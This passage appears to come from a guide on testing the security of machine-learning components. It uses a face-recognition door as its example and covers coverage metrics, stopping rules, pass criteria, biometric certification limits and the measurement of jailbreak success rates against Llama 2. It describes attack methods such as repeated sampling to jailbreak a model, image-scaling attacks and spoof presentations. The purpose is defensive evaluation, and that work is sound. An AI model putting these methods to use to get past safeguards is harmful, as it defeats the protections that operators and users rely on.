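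Suppose the liveness check accepts a picture as live, and the picture's activations are 3 units from those of the nearest live training picture. Suppose also that the training picture's activations are 2 units from those of the nearest fake. The distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is then 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A score this high suggests the picture may be close to the boundary between live and fake, where mistakes are more likely.

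### The evidence against neuron coverage

If coverage measured security testing well, it should correlate with robustness. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 models in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the altered images from each attack, which produced another 75 models. They then calculated the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1, between coverage and two measures of robustness, the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score.

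Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. The only criterion that correlated positively with robustness counts neurons that the tests push above their highest activation in training. That correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all models trained on the same dataset were tested on the same images. The results therefore compare different models, whereas testers want to compare test sets for one model. CLEVER is also only an estimate, and gradient masking can inflate it.

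In a second comparison, more relevant to testers, Dong and colleagues measured how much the altered pictures raised each test set's coverage and whether retraining on such pictures made the model more robust. The increase in coverage was unrelated to the change in robustness, except for a negative correlation for one criterion on CIFAR-10. ETSI cites this study in warning testers not to rely on coverage metrics alone.

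Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tried to raise neuron coverage by adding a reward for activating more neurons to existing attack algorithms. They then checked whether the resulting tests found defects, looked natural, and produced a balanced mix of predicted classes. In most configurations, higher coverage made all three worse. They concluded that neuron coverage may not be a meaningful objective for generating tests.

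*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven criteria across 210 configurations of model, data and test-set size, and also found that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on inputs that raised coverage improved models no more than retraining on inputs that did not, and gradient attacks found more failures.

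*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the faults early work attributed to coverage were found because of the attack algorithms used to generate the tests. It also found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, so a test set can reach every section of every neuron and still miss the adversarial examples in each.

### What its defenders say

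Some researchers concede the weak results and blame them on measuring coverage by single neurons. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure it over a whole layer instead. They list eight requirements for a good criterion and propose one that meets them all, based on how a layer's outputs are distributed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, dispute one of the requirements. They also point out that both camps lack a ground truth for comparing criteria. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's faults, so researchers judge criteria by stand-ins such as the number of adversarial examples found.

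*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser et al., 2020) proposes focusing on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions and using them to judge how varied a test set is in meaning.

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) claim only that their coverage tool's reports help to assess test sets and make it easier to inspect what happens inside a model. Inspection is probably the safest use. If a thousand night-time pictures activate neurons that no earlier test reached, the testers learn that night-time pictures deserve attention, but coverage of 95 per cent would not show that they have tested enough.

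### Covering the conditions at the door

Testers can also measure input coverage in terms a guard would understand. An operational design domain describes the conditions a system is built for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how to turn such a description into a test set, using automatic trains as the main example, and the same steps work for the door.

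The testers choose the conditions that matter and divide each into a few values:

- **Lighting:** daylight, dusk or night
- **Angle:** frontal or turned
- **Mask:** none or surgical mask
- **Presentation:** live person or printed photo

These values give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The list is a partition, meaning that every picture belongs to exactly one combination. With 24, the testers can try them all, but ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once. For the door, six kinds of test are enough:

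| Lighting | Angle | Mask | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Frontal | None | Live person |
| Daylight | Turned | Surgical mask | Printed photo |
| Dusk | Frontal | None | Printed photo |
| Dusk | Turned | Surgical mask | Live person |
| Night | Frontal | Surgical mask | Live person |
| Night | Turned | None | Printed photo |

However, the six tests include a printed photo of a masked face only in daylight. They would miss a weakness that appears only when such a photo is shown in darkness.

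Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing ignores how often each combination occurs. The result then depends on the mix of tests, as it did with the matcher's daylight and dusk faces. In Wiesbrock's example, one tester uses mostly cats and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while another uses mostly dogs and measures 86 per cent for the same classifier.

The remedy is to assign a probability to every combination and draw tests in those proportions. Writing thousands of probabilities by hand is impractical, so the modeller specifies how common each value is and how the values depend on each other, and an algorithm computes the rest. Suppose 20 per cent of visits to the door happen at dusk and 10 per cent involve a mask. If the two were independent, 2 per cent of visits would involve both. But early dusk and colds are both more common in winter, so the modeller might specify that 15 per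 cent of visitors at dusk wear masks, which raises the share to 3 per cent.

According to Wiesbrock, testers should keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each combination. For example, if the matcher fails more often with tinted glasses than with clear ones, "glasses" is too coarse a condition. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly achieve this division systematically with realistic resources.

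Testers can also reuse old results by grouping the pictures by combination and weighting each group by its probability. This works only if every combination that occurs in practice has some pictures, because weighting cannot make up for an empty group.

Even when the test data is perfectly representative, an average can hide a serious weakness. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system for spotting people on railway tracks may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system meets the requirement while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would therefore apply the limit to each group separately. The company should do the same for the groups among its own staff and visitors.

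Representative sampling can also include too few attacks to test security. If one visitor in 10,000 holds up a printed photo (an illustrative figure), a representative sample of 10,000 visits will contain about one such attempt, and the testers will learn almost nothing about the attack the liveness check is there to stop. They need a minimum number of tests, set by the risk analysis, for every combination an attacker could create, however rare it is in daily use. An attacker can also search within a combination for a single picture that works, so equal failure rates for ordinary visitors do not imply equal safety against attack.

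### Which pictures are worth labelling?

The door's camera could supply thousands of pictures a week, but people have to label them. Testers can use test selection metrics to choose which ones to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 such metrics, including random selection, on 13 models. The models recognised digits, classified film reviews, detected malicious Android apps or predicted steering angles. Each metric selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs.

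Zhang and colleagues used pools of inputs that were either all original test data or half original and half shifted. The five kinds of shift were corruption such as blur, adversarial attacks, later data, data from a different source, and altered class proportions. They measured how many mistakes the inputs selected from each pool revealed, how well those inputs could be used to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and how much retraining on them improved the model.

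The table gives averages over the 22 settings with classifiers. The four selection sizes average 125 inputs.

| Selection metric | Mistakes found | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 73.1 |
| Gini, which picks inputs the model is unsure about | 59 | 35.9 |
| Random selection | 16 | 2.0 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 14 | 6.7 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 13.8 |

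DSA was by far the best at finding mistakes but the worst at estimating accuracy, because a selection made up mostly of failures does not represent ordinary use. Neuron coverage found fewer mistakes than random selection, which agrees with the earlier studies. On the models that predict steering angles, however, it found the most mistakes of any method, averaging about 66 against 38 for random selection. The evidence against neuron coverage is therefore weaker for models that output a number instead of a class.

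Retraining classifiers on inputs selected by k-multisection coverage improved them the most, by 4.37 percentage points on average, while retraining on inputs selected by DSA made them slightly worse. Retraining helped much more when the pool contained adversarial inputs than when the model already handled most inputs well.

The rankings changed little from one shift to another, which is encouraging for a company that cannot predict how its visitors or lighting will change. But the largest model had only about 19 million parameters, none of the models recognised faces, and no attacker in the study tried to avoid the selection metric. An intruder who knew that the company labels only surprising pictures could try to look ordinary.

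Zhang and colleagues also grouped similar mistakes, assuming that each group has one underlying cause. In one film-review setting, DSA found 123 mistakes in 2 groups on average, while random selection found 21 mistakes in 4 groups. A long list of failures can therefore come from very few weaknesses. The company should label a random set to estimate the error rate and a second set chosen with DSA to look for failures, and it should not combine the two in its calculations.

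### When to stop attacking

ETSI proposes measuring robustness directly and comparing the result with a goal set before testing. This shows whether the matcher has reached the goal, but not whether the testers have attacked it hard enough for the measurement to be reliable, so they still need a rule for when to stop searching for attacks.

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed amount of effort, such as five days of work or 10,000 queries per picture. This makes the cost predictable, and it allows a fair comparison between two matchers if equally skilled teams test them with the same methods. But the company usually sets the limit to fit its own budget, and a burglar may have a larger one.

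Another rule is to stop when no new kind of failure has appeared for a set period. Suppose a team attacks the door for 100 hours without finding one (an illustrative figure). If new kinds turned up at a steady rate of three per 100 hours, such a quiet period would have a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The team can therefore be fairly confident that its own rate of discovery is now below three per 100 hours. (The next section deals with how many tests a pass requires.)

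That figure depends on the team and its methods as much as on the matcher. A quiet period may only mean that the attack doesn't work. If the matcher hides its gradients, for example, projected gradient descent may find nothing new however long it runs. The developers of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke might have satisfied either stopping rule, and running the old attacks for longer would not have warned them.

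Two teams working independently can estimate how many kinds of failure they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists (illustrative figures). The second team found half of the first team's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of all the kinds, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4. But if both teams read the same papers and use the same tools, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also excludes any kind of failure that neither team could have found.

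No stopping rule can bound what a better attacker would find, because it is based only on the attacks the testers tried. To make the rule harder to satisfy by accident, the company can require that every attack first succeed on a deliberately weakened copy of the matcher, and that the last period without new findings include at least one method new to the team. It should also keep the test pictures and attack code so the testers can resume when someone publishes a stronger attack.

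## What test result should count as a pass?

When the testers stop attacking, somebody has to compare their findings with the acceptance criterion, the result that the company fixed before testing. (A company that waited until it had seen the findings could simply set the limit just above them.) A criterion for an ML component usually takes one of four forms, shown here with illustrative limits:

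- **No failure allowed.** The door must reject every attack on a list, such as printouts of the staff portraits on the company's website.
- **A maximum failure rate with a stated confidence.** The results must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts with a printed photo succeed.
- **No worse than a reference.** A new matcher must resist attacks at least as well as the old one.
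- **A minimum attacker cost.** Nobody may be able to open the door with less than a week's work and €1,000 of equipment.

Requiring a component to withstand every attack on a list suits attacks that anyone could repeat, because an intruder needs only one printout that opens the door. Passing doesn't show whether the component can withstand attacks that aren't on the list.

When a component is compared with a reference, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the component is no worse. Suppose the old matcher accepts 2 of 100 spoofed faces and the new one accepts 5 of 100 (illustrative figures). A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2 to +8 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the new matcher could easily be several points worse. The company should decide in advance how much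 deterioration it would tolerate, say one point, and require the upper end of the interval to stay below that. Running both matchers on the same recordings also helps, because the difference then depends only on the recordings on which they disagree.

### How many clean trials does a pass need?

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the testers need enough attempts that a component this bad would survive them all at most one time in twenty:

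(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the testers need 299 attempts without a success. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995, and for 0.01 per cent they need 29,956. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the required number is roughly 3 ÷ p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

A test can also allow one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which for p = 1 per cent falls below 0.05 at 473 trials. The testers have to choose between this plan and the 299-trial plan, which allows no failures, before they start. If they run 299 trials, see one failure and then add 174 more, a component with a true failure rate of 1 per cent gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

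The zero-failure rule protects the buyer at the developer's expense. A model that truly fails 0.5 per cent of the time is twice as good as the limit requires, but it gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Longer tests that allow some failures are fairer to it:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
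|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 5% | 81% |

A developer needs a much better model to pass the short test reliably. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 74 per cent chance of passing. So a failed short test is weak evidence that a model is bad, and a company that rejects suppliers for failing it will turn away some good ones.

### What breaks the calculation

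The formula treats the trials as random draws from the attacks that the door will face, but an intruder doesn't choose attacks at random. If the testers try 299 randomly chosen spectacle frames and none works, fewer than 1 per cent of such frames probably work, but an intruder with a substitute model can search for one that does. Each trial therefore has to represent a complete attack, including whatever preparation the threat model allows. Such trials are expensive, and few companies could afford 299 of them.

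Trials are also rarely independent. Suppose 30 people make ten attempts each, and the outcomes for one person have a correlation of r = 0.5 (illustrative). A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that N correlated ones are worth, with m trials per person, is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) = 300 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55

If none of the 300 attempts succeeded, the testers could then claim only that the success rate is below about 5 per cent. Recruiting more people would help far more than asking the same people for more attempts.

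If each attempt is independent and has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting in. To keep that total to 5 per cent, the company would need a rate of about 0.05 per cent per attempt, which takes about 5,800 clean trials to demonstrate. Locking the door after five refusals would be much cheaper, and would limit an intruder with a 1 per cent chance per attempt to a total of 4.9 per cent.

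When a language model judges the results, its mistakes can make a zero-failure criterion meaningless. If the judge wrongly labels 3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, a perfect component has only about one chance in 9,000 of completing 299 trials without a reported success, so people have to check every reported success. Missed successes are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look at them. If the judge misses a fifth of successful attacks, 299 clean trials support an upper limit of 1.25 per cent on the attack success rate instead of 1 per cent.

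A test also loses its value when developers can repeat it until they pass. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test. A developer who submits 14 equally bad versions has a 51 per cent chance that at least one passes, even if the testers use fresh inputs each time. If the testers reuse inputs, the developer can also train the model on those it failed. An evaluation programme that NIST announced in July 2026 addresses this by keeping the test data from model developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Developers could still pass by chance after repeated attempts, so the company should also limit the number of submissions or demand stronger evidence from later ones.

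### Error bars for small tests

Many evaluations report an observed rate f with this 95 per cent interval:

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula fails in tests with fewer than a few hundred trials. When a test finds no failures, f is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the testers had proved that the model never fails.

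Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of models with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 questions per test, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. The intervals are likely to be less reliable in security tests, because the failure rates that matter are close to zero. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of tests with 100 trials will find no failures and produce a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate.

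They recommend two replacements for the usual formula, both available in standard software. One is the Wilson interval. For 3 failures in 300 trials, the usual formula gives −0.1 to 2.1 per cent and Wilson gives 0.3 to 2.9 per cent, so with a limit of 2.5 per cent the component would pass under the usual formula but fail under Wilson. The other is a Bayesian interval, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible at first and then updates on the test results. After 299 trials without a failure, it gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, which matches the zero-failure rule almost exactly.

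Neither replacement corrects for correlated trials. An adjustment exists for groups of related questions, such as several questions about one text, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives wrong coverage in small tests. It still produces a zero-width interval when there are no failures. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own failure rate.

NIST published guidance on such problems in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicitly stating the statistical model behind a result. Their approach separates the sources of variation in the results and estimates each test item's difficulty. The guidance responds to evaluations that leave their assumptions unstated, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly, according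 to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

One such confusion is between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents, a distinction that Future Ethics considers directly relevant to buyers. Suppose the company puts 50 hostile prompts to its building assistant 20 times each. The 1,000 answers show quite precisely how the assistant handles those 50 prompts. They show much less about hostile prompts in general, for which the sample size is closer to 50. (In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency also asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for evaluating language models and AI agents.)

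### When can two attack success rates be compared?

A company choosing between two assistants might pick the one with the lower attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a defined goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They require that both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that both measurements be accurate.

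Their main example concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. A published study reported success rates against Llama 2 13B of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an established one. But the researchers generated only one answer per request for the established method, compared with 392 for the new one, eight under each of 49 settings. They counted the new method as successful on a request if the answer that a scoring model rated highest was harmful. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

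Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of Llama 2, collecting 49 answers per request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent under almost all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness of the output. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small chance for others, which made those requests much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

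They also tested requests without a jailbreak, sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high randomness setting. Of these requests, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88 per cent and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of many attempts should show that the attack works better than repeating the unaltered request.

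Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, so a high success rate on them is no reason to fail a model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not.

Even with good requests and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can create a difference that does not exist. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

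TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. But it recognises 76 per cent of successes on system A and 90 per cent on system B, and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on A and 30 per cent on B. The measured rates come out at 46 and 60 per cent, so a buyer would choose A for no good reason.

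If people have checked a sample of answers from each system, the company can solve the equation for α and correct the rates. For A, (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) gives 0.5 again. The correction works badly when attacks rarely succeed, because a small error in the FPR can then be larger than the success rate itself. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) follows up their work. It examines how the conclusions within one benchmark change with the number of attempts, the way of combining them and the choice of judge, for attacks ranging from translation to repeated rephrasing.

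### The limits for spoofed faces

Testers of face recognition have had numerical limits for years. They call an attempt to fool the sensor with a photo, video or mask a presentation attack. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test defences against it, and ISO (2023) lists principles and methods for measuring performance, rules for reporting and a classification of attack types among its contents. The main measures are:

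- **APCER:** the share of attacks that the liveness check takes for a real person.
- **BPCER:** the share of real people that it takes for an attack.
- **IAPAR:** the share of attacks that get through the whole system, liveness check and matcher together.

The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets no pass limits. Suppliers often advertise a "level" under it, but VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out that those levels belong to a testing programme run by the laboratory iBeta. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, the Level 2 test of a liveness check consists of 750 presentations with five types of attack, such as silicone or resin masks, each with a materials budget of $300. At most 1 per cent, or seven presentations, may succeed. Even if all 750 were independent, seven successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about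 1.75 per cent.

The 2023 edition of the standard also requires a combined figure, RIAPAR, which adds the rate of successful attacks to the rate of wrongly rejected users. ID R&D, a supplier of such systems, welcomes it because a product can no longer look secure by rejecting almost everybody. ID R&D also notes that wrong rejections are normally far more common than successful attacks. The sum therefore depends mostly on wrong rejections, and the company guarding a server room should look at the two rates separately.

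The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, sets limits. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes, one for biometric components in devices such as phones and one for remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with an identity document.

| Certification | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected | Spoofs accepted, per attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
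| Component, level 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Component, level 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Component, level 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Component, level 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Remote face check, level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% overall |
| Remote face check, level 2 | 0.033% | 5% or 7%, depending on the document image | 7%, and 4% overall |

(One paragraph of the document assigns the limits for accepted strangers to different component levels, but its statistics section agrees with the table.)

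For the first two error rates, the laboratory must show that the upper end of an 80 per cent confidence interval is below the limit. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's recorded attempts and calculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times, and 80 per cent of the resulting rates must be below the limit. Because it draws people before attempts, the method partly accounts for the correlation between attempts by the same person.

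In a FIDO Alliance simulation with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons, a system could make up to 23 errors and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. Requiring 95 per cent confidence would have lowered that maximum to 17.

When the test finds no errors, the laboratory may use the zero-failure rule, with 1.61 in place of 3 because the confidence level is 80 per cent. With 25 people there are 300 pairs, so the bound is 1.61 ÷ 300, or 0.54 per cent. This bound is optimistic because the pairs are not independent. Each person appears in 24 of them, and one unusually easy face could affect all 24.

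For spoofs, the laboratory tries each of 14 types of attack ten times on each of 15 people, or 150 attempts per type. At most 22 of these may succeed under the 15 per cent limit, and at most 10 under the 7 per cent limit. In remote checks, at most 84 of all 2,100 attempts may succeed. These limits apply to the observed rate, without a confidence interval, so a system with a true rate of exactly 7 per cent for one type of attack has about a 52 per cent chance of passing on that type. The rule for accepted strangers would allow only 7 successes instead of 10.

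The FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to aim for error rates well below the limits, so that they don't fail by bad luck. Most probably do, and the published results support this. According to the Alliance's list of certified products, one remote face check, iProov's Dynamic Liveness, accepted 0.021 per cent of strangers and no spoofs, and rejected 0.14 per cent of genuine users. But a buyer who knows only that a product passed cannot assume it passed by a wide margin.

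The spoof test also sets a minimum effort that a successful attack should require. Six of the 14 attack types are level A, which an amateur can carry out in under a day with standard equipment, for example by showing a photo from social media on a phone. The other eight are level B, which take up to a week and some skill, and include paper masks and videos of the person. The test excludes level C attacks, which use silicone masks and more sophisticated deepfakes. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise the levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads. Level A already includes videos that cheap deepfake tools make from a single photograph.

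These limits may be less useful for the server room. The rate for accepted strangers is based on an impostor who makes no effort, and the component programme covers a device that compares each face with the device owner's, whereas the door compares each face with those of everyone on the staff. With 100 employees and a rate of 0.01 per cent per comparison, a stranger would match somebody about 1 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

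Retries matter more, because remote face checks must stop only after five attempts. If a spoof has an independent 7 per cent chance of passing each attempt, it has about a 30 per cent chance of passing at least one of the five. The laboratory also doesn't test attacks that bypass the camera and feed a false picture into the software. For remote checks, it only verifies that the supplier has documented its protection against these attacks. The company could adopt the test procedure, but it should set lower limits and do its own testing of the cable from the camera.

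(Europe has had requirements of its own since 1 July 2026, when CEN (2026), the European standards committee, brought in a specification for face biometrics with separate requirements for each type of application.)

### What should a certificate for a classifier claim?

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are the main international framework for certifying the security of IT products. A laboratory tests a product against a list of security requirements, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, argues in the review *SoK* that this system has no clear way to state a requirement for a classifier.

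The system works best when evaluators can check a claim item by item. If a manufacturer claims that a router supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. According to Patel, this approach fails for ML components for three reasons. An ML component's behaviour is a learned function, so there is no list to check. Its version changes whenever its parameters do, while a certificate applies to one fixed version. And people find its typical failures, such as adversarial inputs, by searching, so a test procedure can't list them all in advance.

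The requirement could state a failure rate. Biometric evaluations under the Common Criteria already do something like this. ISO's (2020) standard for evaluating spoof detection has clauses on pass criteria, minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. Biometric iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, a set of evaluation activities for biometric products, uses the rates for accepted strangers, rejected users and successful spoofs. So an evaluator can write a testable requirement for a face matcher by specifying the attacks, the size of the test and the maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

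This answers only part of the objection. A rate has to be measured against a defined set of attacks, so the requirement would not cover a new kind of mask or an optimised pattern on a pair of glasses. Vulnerability analysis is supposed to catch such attacks, but in many evaluations it is fairly shallow. Patel describes it as a search of public sources for known weaknesses, followed by tests of whatever the search suggests, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel's argument is strongest for general-purpose assistants, where even the set of attacks is hard to define.

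The argument comes from one person, Patel, who worked mainly on network and server products between 2019 and 2021. It is based on reasoning about how the system works rather than on failed evaluations of classifiers. Patel also suggests that certificates could include more information than the single word "certified". For a classifier, a sensible minimum would be the measured rates, the attack types, the number of trials and the exact parameter file.

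### Releasing a component with known failures

In risk-based test evaluation, a release can go ahead even if it fails a criterion. The company weighs the failure against the cost of repairing it or working around it. The risk that remains, called residual risk, includes both known failures and those the testers missed.

Suppose the door meets every limit except one. A video of an employee on a tablet gets past it in 12 of 150 attempts, and the limit is 10 (all figures in this example are illustrative). If the door locks after five refusals, an intruder with such a video has at most a 34 per cent chance of getting in. If there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody tries this in a given year, and a successful intrusion would cost €100,000, the expected loss is at most about €1,700 a year. Retraining might fix the problem, but the company would then have to repeat all the other tests. Asking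 for a badge as well as a face might cost less and help against many other attacks.

The company would do better to leave the limit at 10, record a failure and let somebody approve the release as an exception, even though the difference between 10 and 12 successes could easily be chance. If it raises the limit to 12 for this supplier, the next one will ask for it to be raised again, to 14.

That person should be someone who answers for the loss, such as the manager responsible for the server room. The testers can report what they found but have no authority over the equipment, and the supplier gains from a release. Patel cites a similar conflict in the Common Criteria, where the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. For leaks of training data, the people at risk are the employees in the photographs, so their representatives or the data protection officer should take part in the decision.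 The written approval should state the failure, the evidence, any restrictions on use and the date the approval expires.

Expected loss understates the risk from some known failures. If one pair of glasses opens the door every time, the average success rate over all glasses may be tiny, but anyone who learns about that pair can get in. The estimate of 5 per cent a year would no longer hold once a burglar had read the test report. The company should repair or block such a failure, whatever its score, and keep the details confidential.

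Delaying a repair has its own risk. Patel describes the dilemma for certified products: customers can install a security update and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version along with its known weakness. Retraining puts the company in the same position, unless it has a rule for which changes require which tests. FIDO Alliance (2024) has such a rule for biometric components:

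| Change after certification | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Minor hardware change that does not affect performance | Amended certificate, after a laboratory reviews the supplier's analysis and test data |
| Major hardware change, or any that affects performance | New certification |
| Minor software change that does not affect matching, such as compiling for a new platform | Amended certificate, with the supplier's justification |
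| Major software change that affects matching, with the same sensor | Amended certificate, after a laboratory retest on the earlier recordings, provided the supplier never received them |
| Any software change together with a new sensor | New certification |

A retrained matcher belongs in the fourth row. Replaying old recordings quickly shows whether it still recognises people, but is a poor test of its resistance to attack, because an intruder would optimise a pattern against the new parameters and the recordings contain only patterns made for the old ones. After every retraining, the company should run the attacks again from the start, at least those its risk analysis ranks highest. If it doesn't trust the supplier, it should also retest after recompiling, since Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour on particular hardware.

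Enrolling a new employee requires no retraining, but it gives a stranger one more face to match. If the staff grows from 100 to 300, the chance of an accidental match roughly triples, so the company has to check the limit again. A newly published attack is another reason to retest an unchanged matcher. FIDO Alliance certificates for remote face checks also expire after three years, even if the product hasn't changed.

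## Do results for a model still hold inside its subsystem?

A measured rate applies to whatever the testers attacked. If they attacked the matcher alone, the rate describes the door only as long as the camera, the liveness check and the door control leave it unchanged. In practice these parts can make it better or worse. (All figures for the door in this section are illustrative.)

### How surrounding parts change a result

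Pre-processing can remove a manipulation. Suppose the cropping code shrinks a face from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to the 112 × 112 that the model accepts, by averaging each block of 10 × 10 pixels. A pattern that brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour then disappears. But an attacker who knows the code can brighten or darken whole blocks, so averaging mainly stops attackers who don't know about it.

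Some scaling code instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, so the model receives only 1 per cent of the original pixels. Anyone who can send a picture file could change those 12,544 pixels so that the model receives an employee's face, while a guard looking at the full-size file still sees the stranger, slightly speckled. The scaling causes this weakness, so testers who feed the model pictures already scaled to 112 × 112 cannot find it.

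The door control also changes the error rate, because it combines results from the many frames the camera takes per visit. Suppose the matcher wrongly accepts a stranger in 1 per cent of frames, and errors are independent between frames. If the door opens when any one of 30 frames matches, the stranger gets in 26 per cent of the time. If the door requires three matches in a row, the chance that any given three consecutive frames all match is one in a million. But errors on frames of the same face are far from independent. In the extreme case, where a stranger gets the same result in every frame, both rules let in 1 per cent of strangers.

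A subsystem can also fail without any of its parts making a mistake. Suppose the liveness check examines the largest face in the picture, while the matcher searches all the faces for the best match. A stranger stands at the door holding a small photo of an employee. The liveness check correctly reports a living person, the matcher correctly recognises the employee, and the door opens. Something similar can happen if the two checks use different frames and the stranger raises the photo in between. The door control might also treat a missing result from the liveness check as approval, so a picture that makes the check time out could help an intruder get in.

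### Adding one part at a time

Testers could go straight to the complete door, but when an attack failed there, they wouldn't know which part had stopped it. It is more informative to add the parts in order:

1. **The model with its pre-processing.** Testers send full-size pictures and save the cropped face and the similarity score.
2. **The decision logic.** They add the threshold, the rule for combining frames and the command to the lock.
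3. **The safeguards.** They add the liveness check and the lockout after five refusals.

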